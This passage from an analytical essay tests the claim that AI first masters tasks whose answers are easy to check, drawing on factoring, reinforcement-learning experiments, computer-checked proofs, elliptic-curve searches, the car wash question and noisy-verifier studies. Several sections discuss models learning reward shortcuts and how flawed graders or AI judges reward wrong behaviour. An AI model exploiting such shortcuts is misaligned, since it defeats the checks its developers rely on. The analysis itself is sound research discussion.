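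If "solved" means that AI produces correct factors, AI can factor any number that people can factor with known methods. Keles's answer to the reply requires a narrower meaning, that the model finds the factors through patterns it learned for itself. Neither Wei's law nor Karpathy's version contains that restriction. A critic who narrows "solved" to exclude a success is doing something similar to a proponent who makes an ad hoc rescue by redefining "verifiable" after each failure.

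The restriction also excludes too much. Today's strongest chess programs combine learned judgment of positions with an explicit search through possible moves. Few people would deny that these programs are good at chess just because part of their strength comes from running an algorithm.

Keles's answer is still partly right. The thesis includes the causal claim that good checks make training work better. If Claude can factor numbers because mathematicians published the number field sieve and programmers published code for it, this success isn't evidence for the causal claim. It supports only the forecast that AI will master checkable tasks, and only for numbers that people already knew how to factor.

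AI has begun to find better methods, which is closer to what Keles had in mind. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor the roughly 308-digit numbers used in an outdated form of encryption. The 617-digit numbers now in common use remain secure.

### Why easy checking doesn't imply easy finding

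Computer scientists describe the gap between checking and finding solutions with two classes of problems, P and NP. They call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient method can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a solution that an efficient method can check. Every problem in P is also in NP. No one has proved whether the two classes are the same, but most researchers expect that they are different.

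Suppose you have a list of 100 large numbers and want to know whether some of them add up to a given total. If someone shows you a suitable group, you can check it by adding up its numbers. But there are about $10^{30}$ possible groups. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but nobody has found one that runs in polynomial time. The problem is NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would give us an efficient method for every problem in NP.

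A trained model is a program. If no efficient program solves a problem, then no training method, however good its verifier, can produce a single model that solves it efficiently for inputs of every size. So unless P equals NP, AI cannot learn to efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

This is a good objection to the unqualified claim that anything checkable will be solved, but it is less useful for predicting which tasks AI will fail at. Complexity theory describes the hardest cases and how the work grows as problems get larger. Sudoku on a grid of any size is NP-complete, but a laptop solves a newspaper Sudoku almost instantly. NP also includes all the easy problems in P, and many practical cases of the hard ones are manageable. Keles therefore goes too far in concluding that one can't expect AI to get better at an NP problem by running a verifier repeatedly,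 unless the AI finds patterns people have missed.

Factoring is also an awkward example for this objection. Nobody has shown that it is NP-complete, and most researchers think it isn't, so it could turn out to be easy even if P and NP are different. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) notes that Shor's algorithm factors in polynomial time but needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has built. A proponent of the thesis therefore can't use P and NP to prove that factoring is impossible, nor can a critic use them to prove that AI will never learn it.

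Some definitions of "verifiable" leave out how hard it is to find an answer. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, calls a task "fully verifiable" if the input determines the output, and gives such tasks a reliability ceiling of 1, the maximum. A 617-digit number has only one prime factorization, so factoring it qualifies. A ceiling of 1 means that the question contains all the information needed to answer it, but to forecast success we would also need to know how much computing it takes to extract the answer.

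### When every attempt fails

Even if an efficient method exists, a model may not find it during training. As the DeepSeek example showed, a problem provides no training signal about correctness when every attempt at it fails.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the model makes $G$ independent attempts. The chance that every one of them fails is $(1-p)^G$, so

$$\text{chance of at least one success} = 1 - (1-p)^G$$

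With 64 attempts per problem, this gives:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 64 | Average number of attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 10 |
| 1% | 47% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 6.2% | 1,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.006% | 1,000,000 |

The checker is perfect in every row. But in the last row, a run of 5.3 million attempts, as long as DeepSeek's, would produce only about five successes. A guess at a factor of RSA-260 is far less likely to succeed, since there are roughly $3 \times 10^{127}$ primes with 130 digits.

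The calculation can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that every problem is equally hard. If a model solves 1% of problems every time and never solves the others, its average success rate is 1%, but it never produces both a right and a wrong attempt at the same problem, so the algorithm has nothing to compare.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a training run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was too hard for the model, so every attempt failed and the computing was wasted, even though there was no bug.

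Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied the problem with a simple puzzle. The model gets a list of connections in a star-shaped network, with several branches leading out from a centre, and has to give the path from the centre to one endpoint. A program can check the answer immediately. With ten branches of ten points each, a small language model never got it right.

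Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods, and the model's success rate stayed at zero with all of them. This was expected for the ordinary method, but the other three had features meant to help with hard problems. One of them, VinePPO, scores each step of an attempt by letting the model finish from that point several times and counting how often it succeeds. The model never succeeded from any point, so every step got the same score. Another method used a different model to finish the attempts. The two helper models they tried could solve about 65% and 85% of the large puzzles, so many steps now received useful-looking scores. The original model still didn't learn, and often ended up repeating characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers were too different from it.

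Training worked once half of the puzzles were smaller, with five branches of five points. The model could sometimes solve these, and it eventually learned the large ones too, with the same training algorithm and the same pass-or-fail check. So an unlearnable task can become learnable without any change to its checker.

The choice of easier puzzles mattered. When the small puzzles had only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then stop. When they had five branches of only two points each, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections. Neither trick worked on the large puzzles.

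This suggests that a lack of rewards isn't the main obstacle to factoring large numbers. A developer could start a model on two-digit numbers, where it would earn plenty of rewards, and gradually move to larger ones. But if the model learned trial division this way, its method would stop being useful as the numbers grew, as happened with the model that learned to explore two branches. To keep improving, it would have to discover something like a sieve, and even that would eventually become too slow.

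### Keles's revision

After the factoring example, Keles proposed a new slogan, "verifiable progress is the limit", meaning that a check has to show how wrong an answer is, or at least let you compare two answers. Keles says games and programming allow this, but a failed factorization teaches you nothing about how to do better.

Four months earlier, Wei's list had included something similar, continuous reward, but only as one of five helpful properties. Keles treats it as necessary for AI to succeed. This is a stronger claim, so it should be easier to refute.

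If the claim means that wrong attempts must get partial credit, it is false. DeepSeek's model already got some mathematics problems right, and it improved greatly in training that graded its final answers only as pass or fail.

If "verifiable progress" means only that some attempts must score better than others, the claim follows from the training formula and predicts very little. Whether a task offered verifiable progress would then also depend on the model.

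A more useful version of the claim lies between the two. Partial credit should determine whether a model learns when it almost never succeeds, and should matter much less when it succeeds fairly often. This prediction could turn out to be wrong, and anyone can estimate the success rate before training starts.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for the part about rare success. They used puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tapes. They invented a new programming language for the puzzles, so a model couldn't have seen solutions written in it. On one family of puzzles, a small model solved none, even with 128 attempts at each. Training it with a pass-or-fail reward didn't improve its performance.

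They then gave partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed. The model improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs passing every test. Next they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, starting from this partly trained model. The rate of full success stayed below 1% for about 450 steps. Then it rose suddenly, and the final model solved the whole family of puzzles.

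This supports Keles, because training that had failed without partial credit succeeded with it. But partial credit alone didn't teach the model to write correct programs. It mainly helped the model succeed occasionally, after which the model could learn from the pass-or-fail check. With the star-shaped networks, easier puzzles got the model to that point without any partial credit on the hard ones, while the step-by-step scores failed to. If Keles also counted a series of easier puzzles as verifiable progress, the revision would fit both experiments, but it would then be hard to find a learnable task that lacks verifiable progress.

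Partial credit can also be misleading. Suppose a model is trying to factor 91 and earns more credit the closer its product is to 91. The guess 9 × 10 misses by 1, so it scores higher than 7 × 12, which misses by 7, even though 7 is a factor of 91 and neither 9 nor 10 is. Training on this score would teach the model to find numbers with roughly the right product, which is easy but almost useless for factoring.

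The quadratic sieve, by contrast, has a good measure of progress. Each suitable remainder it finds can be checked on its own, and once it has enough of them, it can almost always factor the number. So progress on factoring can be verified when running a sieve but not when guessing factors. Whether a task has the property Keles requires can therefore depend on already knowing a good method, which makes the property hard to use for forecasting what AI will discover.

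### The proofs of 2026

Computer-checked proofs are a harder test of the revision. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a complete proof or rejects it, and a rejection doesn't show whether the general approach was promising. In March 2025, Keles called theorem provers imperfect sources of feedback for this reason, but still hoped that AI would outdo people at proofs. On a strict reading of the revision, AI should have made slow progress on long proofs.

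According to Newsroom America, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic announced in the same month that Claude had found a proof separating VP from VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, according to Eisele.

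A defender of the revision can reply that long proofs do offer partial credit, because they consist of lemmas, smaller results that Lean can check separately. Suppose a proof needs 20 lemmas and a model has a 10% chance of proving each one. The chance of getting all 20 right in a single attempt is $0.1^{20}$, or one in a hundred billion billion. But if the model can check each lemma and keep the ones that pass, it needs about ten attempts per lemma, or about 200 in all.

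But this calculation assumes that someone already has the right list of lemmas. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that it will help. A model could divide the Riemann hypothesis into two lemmas, 1 + 1 = 2 and the Riemann hypothesis itself. After proving the first, it would have finished half of its lemmas and be no closer to a proof. The number of lemmas proved measures progress only if the plan is good, and judging a plan is one of the hardest parts of mathematics.

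A person did some of that judging for the Riemann hypothesis. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". An expert who recognizes a promising plan gives a kind of partial credit that no automatic check provides. The success therefore doesn't show that Lean's check was enough by itself, or that checkable lemmas were what had been missing.

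The proofs are evidence against the revision if a proof checker's feedback counts as pass-or-fail, but they fit the revision if each proven lemma counts as partial credit. Nearly every long task has parts, so a defender could nearly always find something to call partial credit after AI succeeds. To make a real prediction, the defender would have to specify beforehand which intermediate results count, and then show that a model succeeds more often when it can check those results separately than when it can check only the finished proof.

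### The search for high-rank elliptic curves

The search for unusual elliptic curves comes closer to meeting that standard, because mathematicians had measures of progress before they used AI. An elliptic curve is an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. Some of these curves have infinitely many points whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions, all of which can be built from a small number of starting points. The rank is the number of independent starting points needed to produce infinite families. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and mathematicians have spent decades looking for curves of higher rank.

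A claimed record is easy to check. The web page *Rank ≥ 32* gives the equation of one curve and the coordinates of 32 points. A program can confirm that each point satisfies the equation and that the points are independent. This proves that the curve's rank is at least 32, though not that it is exactly 32.

The search also provides two kinds of feedback before it succeeds. First, a curve of rank 29 is closer to the goal than one of rank 5. Second, some statistics can suggest a curve's rank before anyone has found its points. In *Murmurations, Mestre–Nagao sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for elliptic curves*, Bieri, Costa and colleagues trained neural networks on numbers derived from counting a curve's solutions modulo each of many primes, and the networks predicted ranks with high accuracy. A searcher can use statistics that are quick to compute to discard most candidates and spend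 time on the promising ones. Someone guessing at factors has no comparable way to identify promising guesses.

If Keles is right, AI should do better here than at factoring, and it did. Mathematicians took 18 years to get from rank 28 to rank 29. In August 2026, Alpöge and Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within a few days. In *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, Bischoff calls their prompt relatively simple. The entry for the second curve on the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard is dated 23 August, three days after the first.

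The later results are harder to explain by checks or partial credit. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported on 19 November that people using AI had searched about $10^{19}$ curves and found three of rank at least 32, but none known to be higher. A curve of rank 33 would be just as easy to check, and the same statistics would help to find it. All the new records relied on a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, which produces high-rank curves by cutting a suitable surface in the right way. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist in the search, found several other good surfaces from August onward. But Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, saw no sign that anyone knew how to produce arbitrarily high ranks.

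Three months is too short to conclude that the search has stalled. But the available technique seems to explain the record at least as well as the quality of the check does. Elkies had already shown people where to look, and good checks and useful statistics let AI search that productive area very quickly.

Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* listed finding a curve of rank 30 as an open challenge for AI and described a solution as "easy to verify". Epoch hoped that an AI would need a useful new idea to find one. Epoch now lists the problem as solved, which is correct because the task was to supply a curve and 30 independent points. Its verifier could check those, but not whether the idea behind them was new.

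## Other causes named to explain the exceptions

Factoring large numbers is hard for everyone, so a proponent of the verifiability thesis can blame AI's failures on the task's difficulty. That explanation doesn't work when AI gets something wrong that is easy for people and easy to check. One such question spread on social media in February 2026: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? You should drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. In a later test of 53 models, only five consistently got it right.

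Karpathy brought up the car wash in an interview that April, asking how a model that can rework a 100,000-line program could tell him to walk there (Karpathy, 2026, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*). His explanation is "some combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care'". Companies build more training environments for tasks worth a lot of money, and he thinks they leave out many others they could check.

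Adding a cause is a reasonable way to explain an exception, since nobody thinks good checks are all that matters. But by Lakatos's test, the added cause improves the thesis only if it leads to new predictions and some come true.

### What the car wash question measures

A program can check the answer by looking for the word "drive", but a model could pass without noticing that the car must be at the car wash. Li and colleagues point out that it may favour driving as the safer answer. You can test for this by asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that understood the first question will now say "walk".

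They wrote 100 pairs of questions like this, in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the hidden requirement and reverses the right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 got nearly every question right when the requirement applied, but it still chose the cautious option 18% of the time when it didn't. GPT-5.4 did so 31% of the time, and human raters about 10%. If a developer trained a model only on questions where the requirement applies, the check would reward the model for always being cautious.

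So building a good check for this ability takes some work. Li and colleagues had five people judge every version of 141 scenarios, and kept 100. After that, a program can mark any number of answers. A proponent of the claim therefore can't easily blame the car wash failure on the task being uncheckable. Karpathy's explanation, that companies hadn't trained for it, is more plausible.

Li and colleagues have a more specific explanation. They measured how strongly seven models with public weights preferred walking to driving for trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The two curves had the same shape, and the need to bring the car to the car wash only shifted the curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. That need should have settled the question, but six of the models said "walk" to the car wash at short distances and switched to "drive"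 only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

If models weigh the misleading detail against the hidden requirement in this way, they should do better when the detail is weaker. In 19 scenarios, each with three strengths of misleading detail, accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest to 76.1% with the middle one and 84.3% with the weakest. The "labs care" explanation doesn't predict this pattern. The two explanations are still compatible, because a lack of training could be why models weigh details badly.

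Models can also get the question right with a different prompt and no further training. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times and got no correct answers. With instructions to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result, the model was right 85% of the time. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 with those instructions alone, but only 0–30% of the time when they were part of a longer prompt from a commercial product.

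Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, gave 12 models 1,145 questions with similar traps. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases. The researchers had selected questions that made models fail, so the failure rate in everyday use is probably lower. Models that had gone along with an impossible request could often state the relevant fact when the researchers removed the distracting framing.

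This suggests that the models often had the knowledge but lacked practice in using it. If Karpathy is right, training on paired questions should fix the problem even for questions outside the training set. These studies changed only the prompts, so they don't test this prediction.

### A formula with four factors

The summary that Karpathy posted after the interview turns his remark into what it calls a rough formula:

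$$\text{capability spike} \approx \text{verifiability} \times \text{training attention} \times \text{data coverage} \times \text{economic value}$$

A capability spike is a task at which a model is unusually good. An AI wrote the summary, including the formula, from the transcript and Karpathy's earlier posts. The formula doesn't appear in the transcript. When Karpathy published the summary, he explained how it was written and said he had read it and found no glaring mistakes. In a post on X at the end of April, Karpathy (2026) said he was "still not 100% satisfied" with his account of why AI is so uneven.

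Nobody has a scale for any of the four factors. Suppose we rate the car wash question 1 for verifiability, and a model scores 0.1 on it. The formula is correct if the other three factors multiply to 0.1. If the next model scores 0.9, the formula is still correct if they now multiply to 0.9. As long as people estimate those factors from the result, no result can contradict the formula.

If its factors were measured, the formula would make some real predictions. If each factor ran from 0 to 1, the product could never be larger than the smallest factor, so AI could never be very good at something that is hard to check. Because the formula multiplies the factors instead of adding them, it also implies that attention improves AI more where checking is easy. If a company gave the same amount of training to two tasks that were equally valuable and equally well covered by data, AI should improve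 more at the one that is easier to check.

Economic value probably shouldn't be in the formula. In the post on X, Karpathy says that revenue determines what companies put into their training data. If so, value matters only because it leads to more attention and data, which the formula already includes.

Training attention is harder to deal with, because outsiders can't see what companies train on. Karpathy says that models come without a manual, and that users have to explore which tasks reinforcement learning covered: "If you are in the circuits that were part of reinforcement learning, you fly." But if users infer what the company trained on from what the model does well, they can't use that training to explain why it does well. Karpathy comes close to doing this himself. When models kept failing to simplify a small program of his, he said it felt like being "outside the RL circuits". A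 company's own staff could avoid the problem, since they know what went into the training.

Attention is also hard to separate from verifiability because companies can most easily build training environments for tasks they can check. A proponent could say that checkability is still the underlying cause, since it attracted the attention, but that wouldn't tell us whether AI would do just as well at a hard-to-check task if a company spent as much on it. To find out, we need tasks that have only one of the two, such as checkable tasks that companies neglect.

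### The chess example

Karpathy's historical example is chess. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, and some people took this as a sign of general progress. Karpathy thinks the main reason was a large amount of chess data in GPT-4's pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI confirmed part of this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which reports that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, but only those between players rated 1800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player.

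The games' presence in the data doesn't prove that they caused the improvement. The blogger dynomight later played 13 language models against the chess program Stockfish on its easiest setting, and one version of GPT-3.5 did far better than all the others. *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* lists four possible reasons, each of which would account for this result. Training a model to follow instructions might destroy its chess ability, this version might have seen more chess games, its architecture might be different, or different types of data might compete with each other.

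Dynomight then tested whether the prompt format had hidden other models' ability at chess. The successful model continued a text, while most of the others took their input as a conversation. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, describes how dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as the successful model by changing the prompts. At least some of the gap that had looked like a difference in training data therefore came from the prompts.

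If Karpathy is right about GPT-4, the chess example supports data coverage as a separate cause. It can't support verifiability, because chess was as easy to check for GPT-3.5 as for GPT-4.

### Training on a neglected task

Karpathy's advice to company founders contains the most testable version of the "labs care" explanation. He says that reinforcement learning will work on a checkable task even if the big companies ignore it, so a founder can build a training environment and get a model that works pretty well. If models do badly at a checkable task because companies have neglected it, then training a model on that task should make it much better at it.

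In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) show that neglected tasks of this kind exist. They gave five models 80 programming problems and ran every program on six test cases. The best models solved all 80 in Python and in JavaScript. The researchers then asked for the same programs in five deliberately strange languages, including one written only in spaces, tabs and line breaks, and one that reads like a Shakespeare play. No model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any of these five languages, even with several attempts and feedback from error messages.

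The tests were the same in every language, so the quality of the check can't explain the difference. Companies also have little reason to train models on these languages. On the code-sharing site GitHub, Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 projects tagged as Python and 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck, the most popular of the five.

But the languages are also hard by design, and the results don't match the amount of available code very closely. Models did best in Befunge-98, which had 86 projects, and solved nothing in Whitespace, which had 125. The researchers only tested existing models, so the study doesn't show what targeted training would achieve. The newest models were from early 2026, and later ones may do better.

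The experiment with Manufactoria puzzles did include targeted training, and it used a language too new for any company to have trained on. With partial credit, the small model learned to solve a whole family of puzzles, as we would expect from Karpathy's advice.

Chess fits the claim less well. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) describes training language models on chess puzzles, with a separate chess-playing network scoring each move. Accuracy levelled off at 25–30%, compared with 60–80% for human experts. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) found a similar plateau, though its model learned to make fewer illegal moves and stopped announcing false checkmates. A computer can check legality, checkmate and the best move in a puzzle, so a lack of good checks doesn't explain why training helped with the first two and stalled on the third.

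Specialised programs have beaten the best human chess players for decades, so chess fits the claim that AI masters checkable tasks. But it is an exception to the narrower claim that a language model will learn such a task if someone trains it against a good check.

*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* suggests that the models had seen too little about chess in pretraining. This adds data coverage as a cause, and a test of this explanation succeeded. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Stockfish to find the best moves in about 40,000 puzzles. They gave the solutions to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, and told it to explain each one as if it were working out the answer. A small model, initially with near-zero accuracy, learned to imitate these explanations, then practised on about 40,000 other puzzles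 with a pass-or-fail check and reached 48.1% accuracy.

By Lakatos's standard, this is a good addition, because it told researchers what to change and the change worked. But it gives the check a fairly small role. Imitation alone had already brought the model to 40.9%, so practice against the check added only about 7 points. (The check may still have been necessary for those points, and Stockfish had also supplied the solutions behind the explanations.)

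It also isn't clear whether a score of 48.1% means that chess yielded to targeted training. That is a large improvement for a small model, but GPT-5 scored 76.7% on the same puzzles. Anyone who predicts that a neglected task will yield to training should say beforehand how much improvement they expect and how much training it will take.

### Factors in Wei's Stanford talk

According to a summary of a 2025 talk at Stanford, *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, Wei also expects AI to improve fastest at tasks that are digital, easy for humans and rich in data. Anyone can estimate these properties before training starts, which is an advantage over training attention. But models failed the car wash question, which is digital and very easy for humans, and AI became good early at competition mathematics, which is hard for nearly everyone. Wei offers these properties only as rules of thumb, so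 a few exceptions don't refute them.

The most useful part is Wei's exception to the rule about data. If a task has a single clear measure of success, AI can produce its own data by practising, as AlphaZero did by playing chess against itself, so a shortage of data shouldn't matter much when there is a good check. The language models that stalled at chess are evidence against that, at least at the scale of those experiments. They had a clear measure of success, yet the later model improved much more after its developers gave it explanations to imitate. Wei's exception may hold only for models that already succeed fairly often, or for much longer training runs.

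The investment firm Founder Collective argues that these factors all reduce to verifiability. Its *Asymmetry of Verification* discusses Wei's example of translation into Tlingit, an Indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada. AI translates well between common languages but struggles with Tlingit because so little Tlingit text exists. Founder Collective calls the task "unverifiable at scale" and concludes that the shortage of data breaks the verification loop.

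This makes the thesis harder to refute, because a failure caused by missing data now counts as evidence for it. But missing data is a different problem from difficulty in checking answers. A fluent speaker can check a Tlingit translation, even if few speakers are available. To separate the two causes, a developer could pay speakers to mark one model's translations and spend the same amount on new Tlingit text for an identical model. If the second model improved far more, the shortage of text would have been the main obstacle.

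Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, treats novelty as a second cause, separate from verifiability. Liang models how much human effort AI-assisted work requires, and scores each task separately on how easily a computer can check it and on its novelty, which is the share of decisions in which the AI can't reliably predict what the person wants. Standard reports are hard to check automatically but involve little novelty, so Liang expects AI to write them and people to review them. If the same distinction applies to how AI learns, AI would become good at routine work before original work, even when both are equally hard to check. One could test that by rating the novelty of tasks in advance.

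### Success where checking is costly

Standard reports are the opposite kind of exception, in which AI does well at a task that has no easy check. The most familiar example is fluent prose. According to *AI in 2025*, another account of the Stanford talk, Wei recalled that for a long time ChatGPT answered that 9.11 was greater than 9.9. A computer can check that comparison instantly, but it has no similarly easy way to check whether an essay reads well. Yet ChatGPT was writing fluent essays while it still got the comparison wrong. In this case AI first learned the task that was harder to check, so the thesis fails as a forecast.

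Freelance work is a more demanding example. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often reviewers judge the result to be at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* in November 2026.

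AI still falls short on most of these projects, while computer-checked proofs have settled famous conjectures, so AI is still further along on checkable work. But anyone who expected in 2025 that AI would improve slowly at work that is hard to check would not have predicted a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months.

Anthropic's table also gives a score of about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5, another of its recent models. Freelance projects are equally easy to check whichever model does them, so ease of checking can't explain why Fable scored about twice as high. Anthropic may have had better checks for training Fable, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

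Proponents have three replies to successes like these.

#### Generalization from checkable tasks

The first reply is that practice on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. Karpathy mentions this possibility in *Verifiability* with the words "fingers crossed". It is plausible for freelance work, because a model that has learned to write programs and correct its own errors can use those skills in many projects.

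Skill at programming didn't stop models from recommending a walk to the car wash, so a proponent has to say in advance where the benefits of training on checkable tasks will appear. They could estimate how much each uncheckable task has in common with the checkable ones, and predict, for example, that models will improve more at freelance projects that involve a lot of programming than at those that depend on a good ear for music. A developer could also train one model only on checkable tasks, give an identical model the same amount of other training, and compare their freelance work. The chess experiments suggest the benefits may not extend far beyond the trained task, since learning to avoid illegal moves didn't make the model much better at finding good ones.

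#### Imitation

Imitation is the obvious explanation for fluent prose. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and nobody has to judge whether each sentence is good. Karpathy calls imitation a "weaker means" of learning than practice against a check. Wei similarly says in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* that imitation is useful at first, to get a model to succeed some of the time, but that "beating the teacher" requires a model to learn from its own attempts.

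This reply makes a new prediction. On tasks that AI has learned only by imitation, it should level off at about the standard of the people it imitates, and on tasks with good checks it should be able to go further. The chess model fits this prediction surprisingly well. Its teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 40.8% of the test puzzles on its own. The small model reached 40.9% by imitation and improved further only after practising against a check. The match may be partly luck, because the teacher had the solutions when it wrote its explanations, so its unaided score wasn't a strict limit on the small model.

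The Remote Labor Index hasn't yet tested this prediction. If an AI's work had exactly the same range of quality as human professionals' work, and there were no ties, reviewers would judge it at least as good about half the time. A score of 41.3% is below that, so imitation could in principle explain it. A score of 90% would be much harder to explain by imitation of typical professionals, though a model might reach it by imitating only the best. A proponent who relies on imitation should therefore say, before the next results come out, whose work the AI is imitating.

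#### AI judges and rubrics

The third reply is that these tasks have become checkable. Karpathy says in the interview that "almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent", and suggests that a council of AI judges could give reasonable scores even for writing. A rubric, a list of specific requirements, can make such judgments more consistent. If companies trained their models this way, progress on prose and freelance work would support the thesis.

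The measurement also has to cover the right cases. In an earlier part of their study, Li and colleagues used an AI judge to grade answers to questions with a hidden requirement. Two people reviewed 300 of the answers and agreed with the judge 89.7% of the time. But when the hidden requirement no longer applied, a judge whose instructions mentioned it marked nearly every correct answer as wrong. A developer who relied only on the 89.7% figure could train a model to apply requirements that weren't there.

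A judge's accuracy can also vary depending on which model's work it marks, so the proponent has to measure accuracy on that model's work. The thesis would then predict more improvement where the judges are more accurate. If AI improved just as quickly at kinds of writing that the judges often misjudged, the judges would not explain the progress well.

### Is next-word prediction a form of checking?

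A proponent could go further and say that prose was checkable from the beginning. In pretraining, a model sees part of a text and gives every possible next word a probability. The training program then looks at the word that actually came next and computes a penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = -\ln p(\text{actual next word})$$

The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the right word a probability of 50%, and about 4.6 if the probability was 1%. (Models actually predict pieces of words, but the principle is the same.) This check has all five of Wei's properties. Each prediction has one recorded answer, the program can check millions of predictions quickly and in parallel, the score is exact, and a near miss gets a smaller penalty than a complete failure.

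Counting this as verification would reconcile the thesis with the example of fluent prose, but it would remove almost everything that made the thesis interesting. People have written about business strategy, diets and relationships as well as mathematics, so all of these would be verifiable, and the thesis would no longer explain why AI is better at mathematics than at strategy. It would come close to what Wei (2024) wrote a year earlier in the slides *Intuitions on Language Models*, that "language models will learn what is in the data". That claim isn't a tautology, since a model could fail to learn from its data, but it is about data rather than how easily someone can check a result.

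Predicting text and giving good advice are different tasks, and a check on the first doesn't make the second checkable. The program checks only whether the model predicted the text, and the text can be bad. If an article recommends a diet of bison and broccoli, the model gets full credit for predicting "broccoli", whether or not the diet is healthy. Similarly, a model that learns from human chess games gets credit for predicting a player's blunder, while Stockfish would mark the move as a mistake. Text prediction is itself very checkable, and AI has become extremely good at it, which supports the claim that AI masters checkable tasks first.

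## Experiments that change the checker and keep the task fixed

Chess puzzles, freelance projects and questions about car washes differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much of AI's success or failure at them is due to how they are checked. Researchers can remove most of those differences by training copies of one model on the same problems for the same number of steps, with a different checker for each copy. The copies have the same starting knowledge, problem difficulty and amount of training, so if one learns more, the checker is the most likely reason. This tests the causal half of the verifiability thesis, that good checks make training work better.

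The causal claim implies a prediction for each way of spoiling a check:

- If the checker makes more mistakes, the model should improve less. If its verdicts have nothing to do with correctness, the model shouldn't improve at all, and if they favour wrong answers, it should get worse.
- If the checker scores fewer attempts, the model should learn more slowly.
- If the verdicts arrive late, the model should improve less per week, but about as much per scored attempt.
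- If the checker stops giving partial credit, a model that almost never succeeds should stop learning, while one that succeeds fairly often should lose little.

### Adding random mistakes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction about mistakes in *Rate or Fate?*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They checked each program with a set of tests, then flipped some of the results at random. They controlled the rates of false acceptance and false rejection separately and ran each setting five times.

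Suppose the checker accepts a fraction $a$ of wrong programs and rejects a fraction $b$ of right ones. A right program then earns an average reward of $1-b$ and a wrong one earns $a$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

A perfect checker has a $J$ of 1 and a coin toss has a $J$ of 0. If $J$ is negative, wrong programs earn more than right ones. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems at the first attempt. After training, it did as follows:

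| False acceptance | False rejection | $J$ | Problems solved | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

This is good evidence for the causal claim. Only the verdicts changed, and the results fell in the predicted order, including the collapse when the verdicts slightly favoured wrong programs. (Part of that collapse may have another cause, since the software gave no reward to programs that ran over the length limit.)

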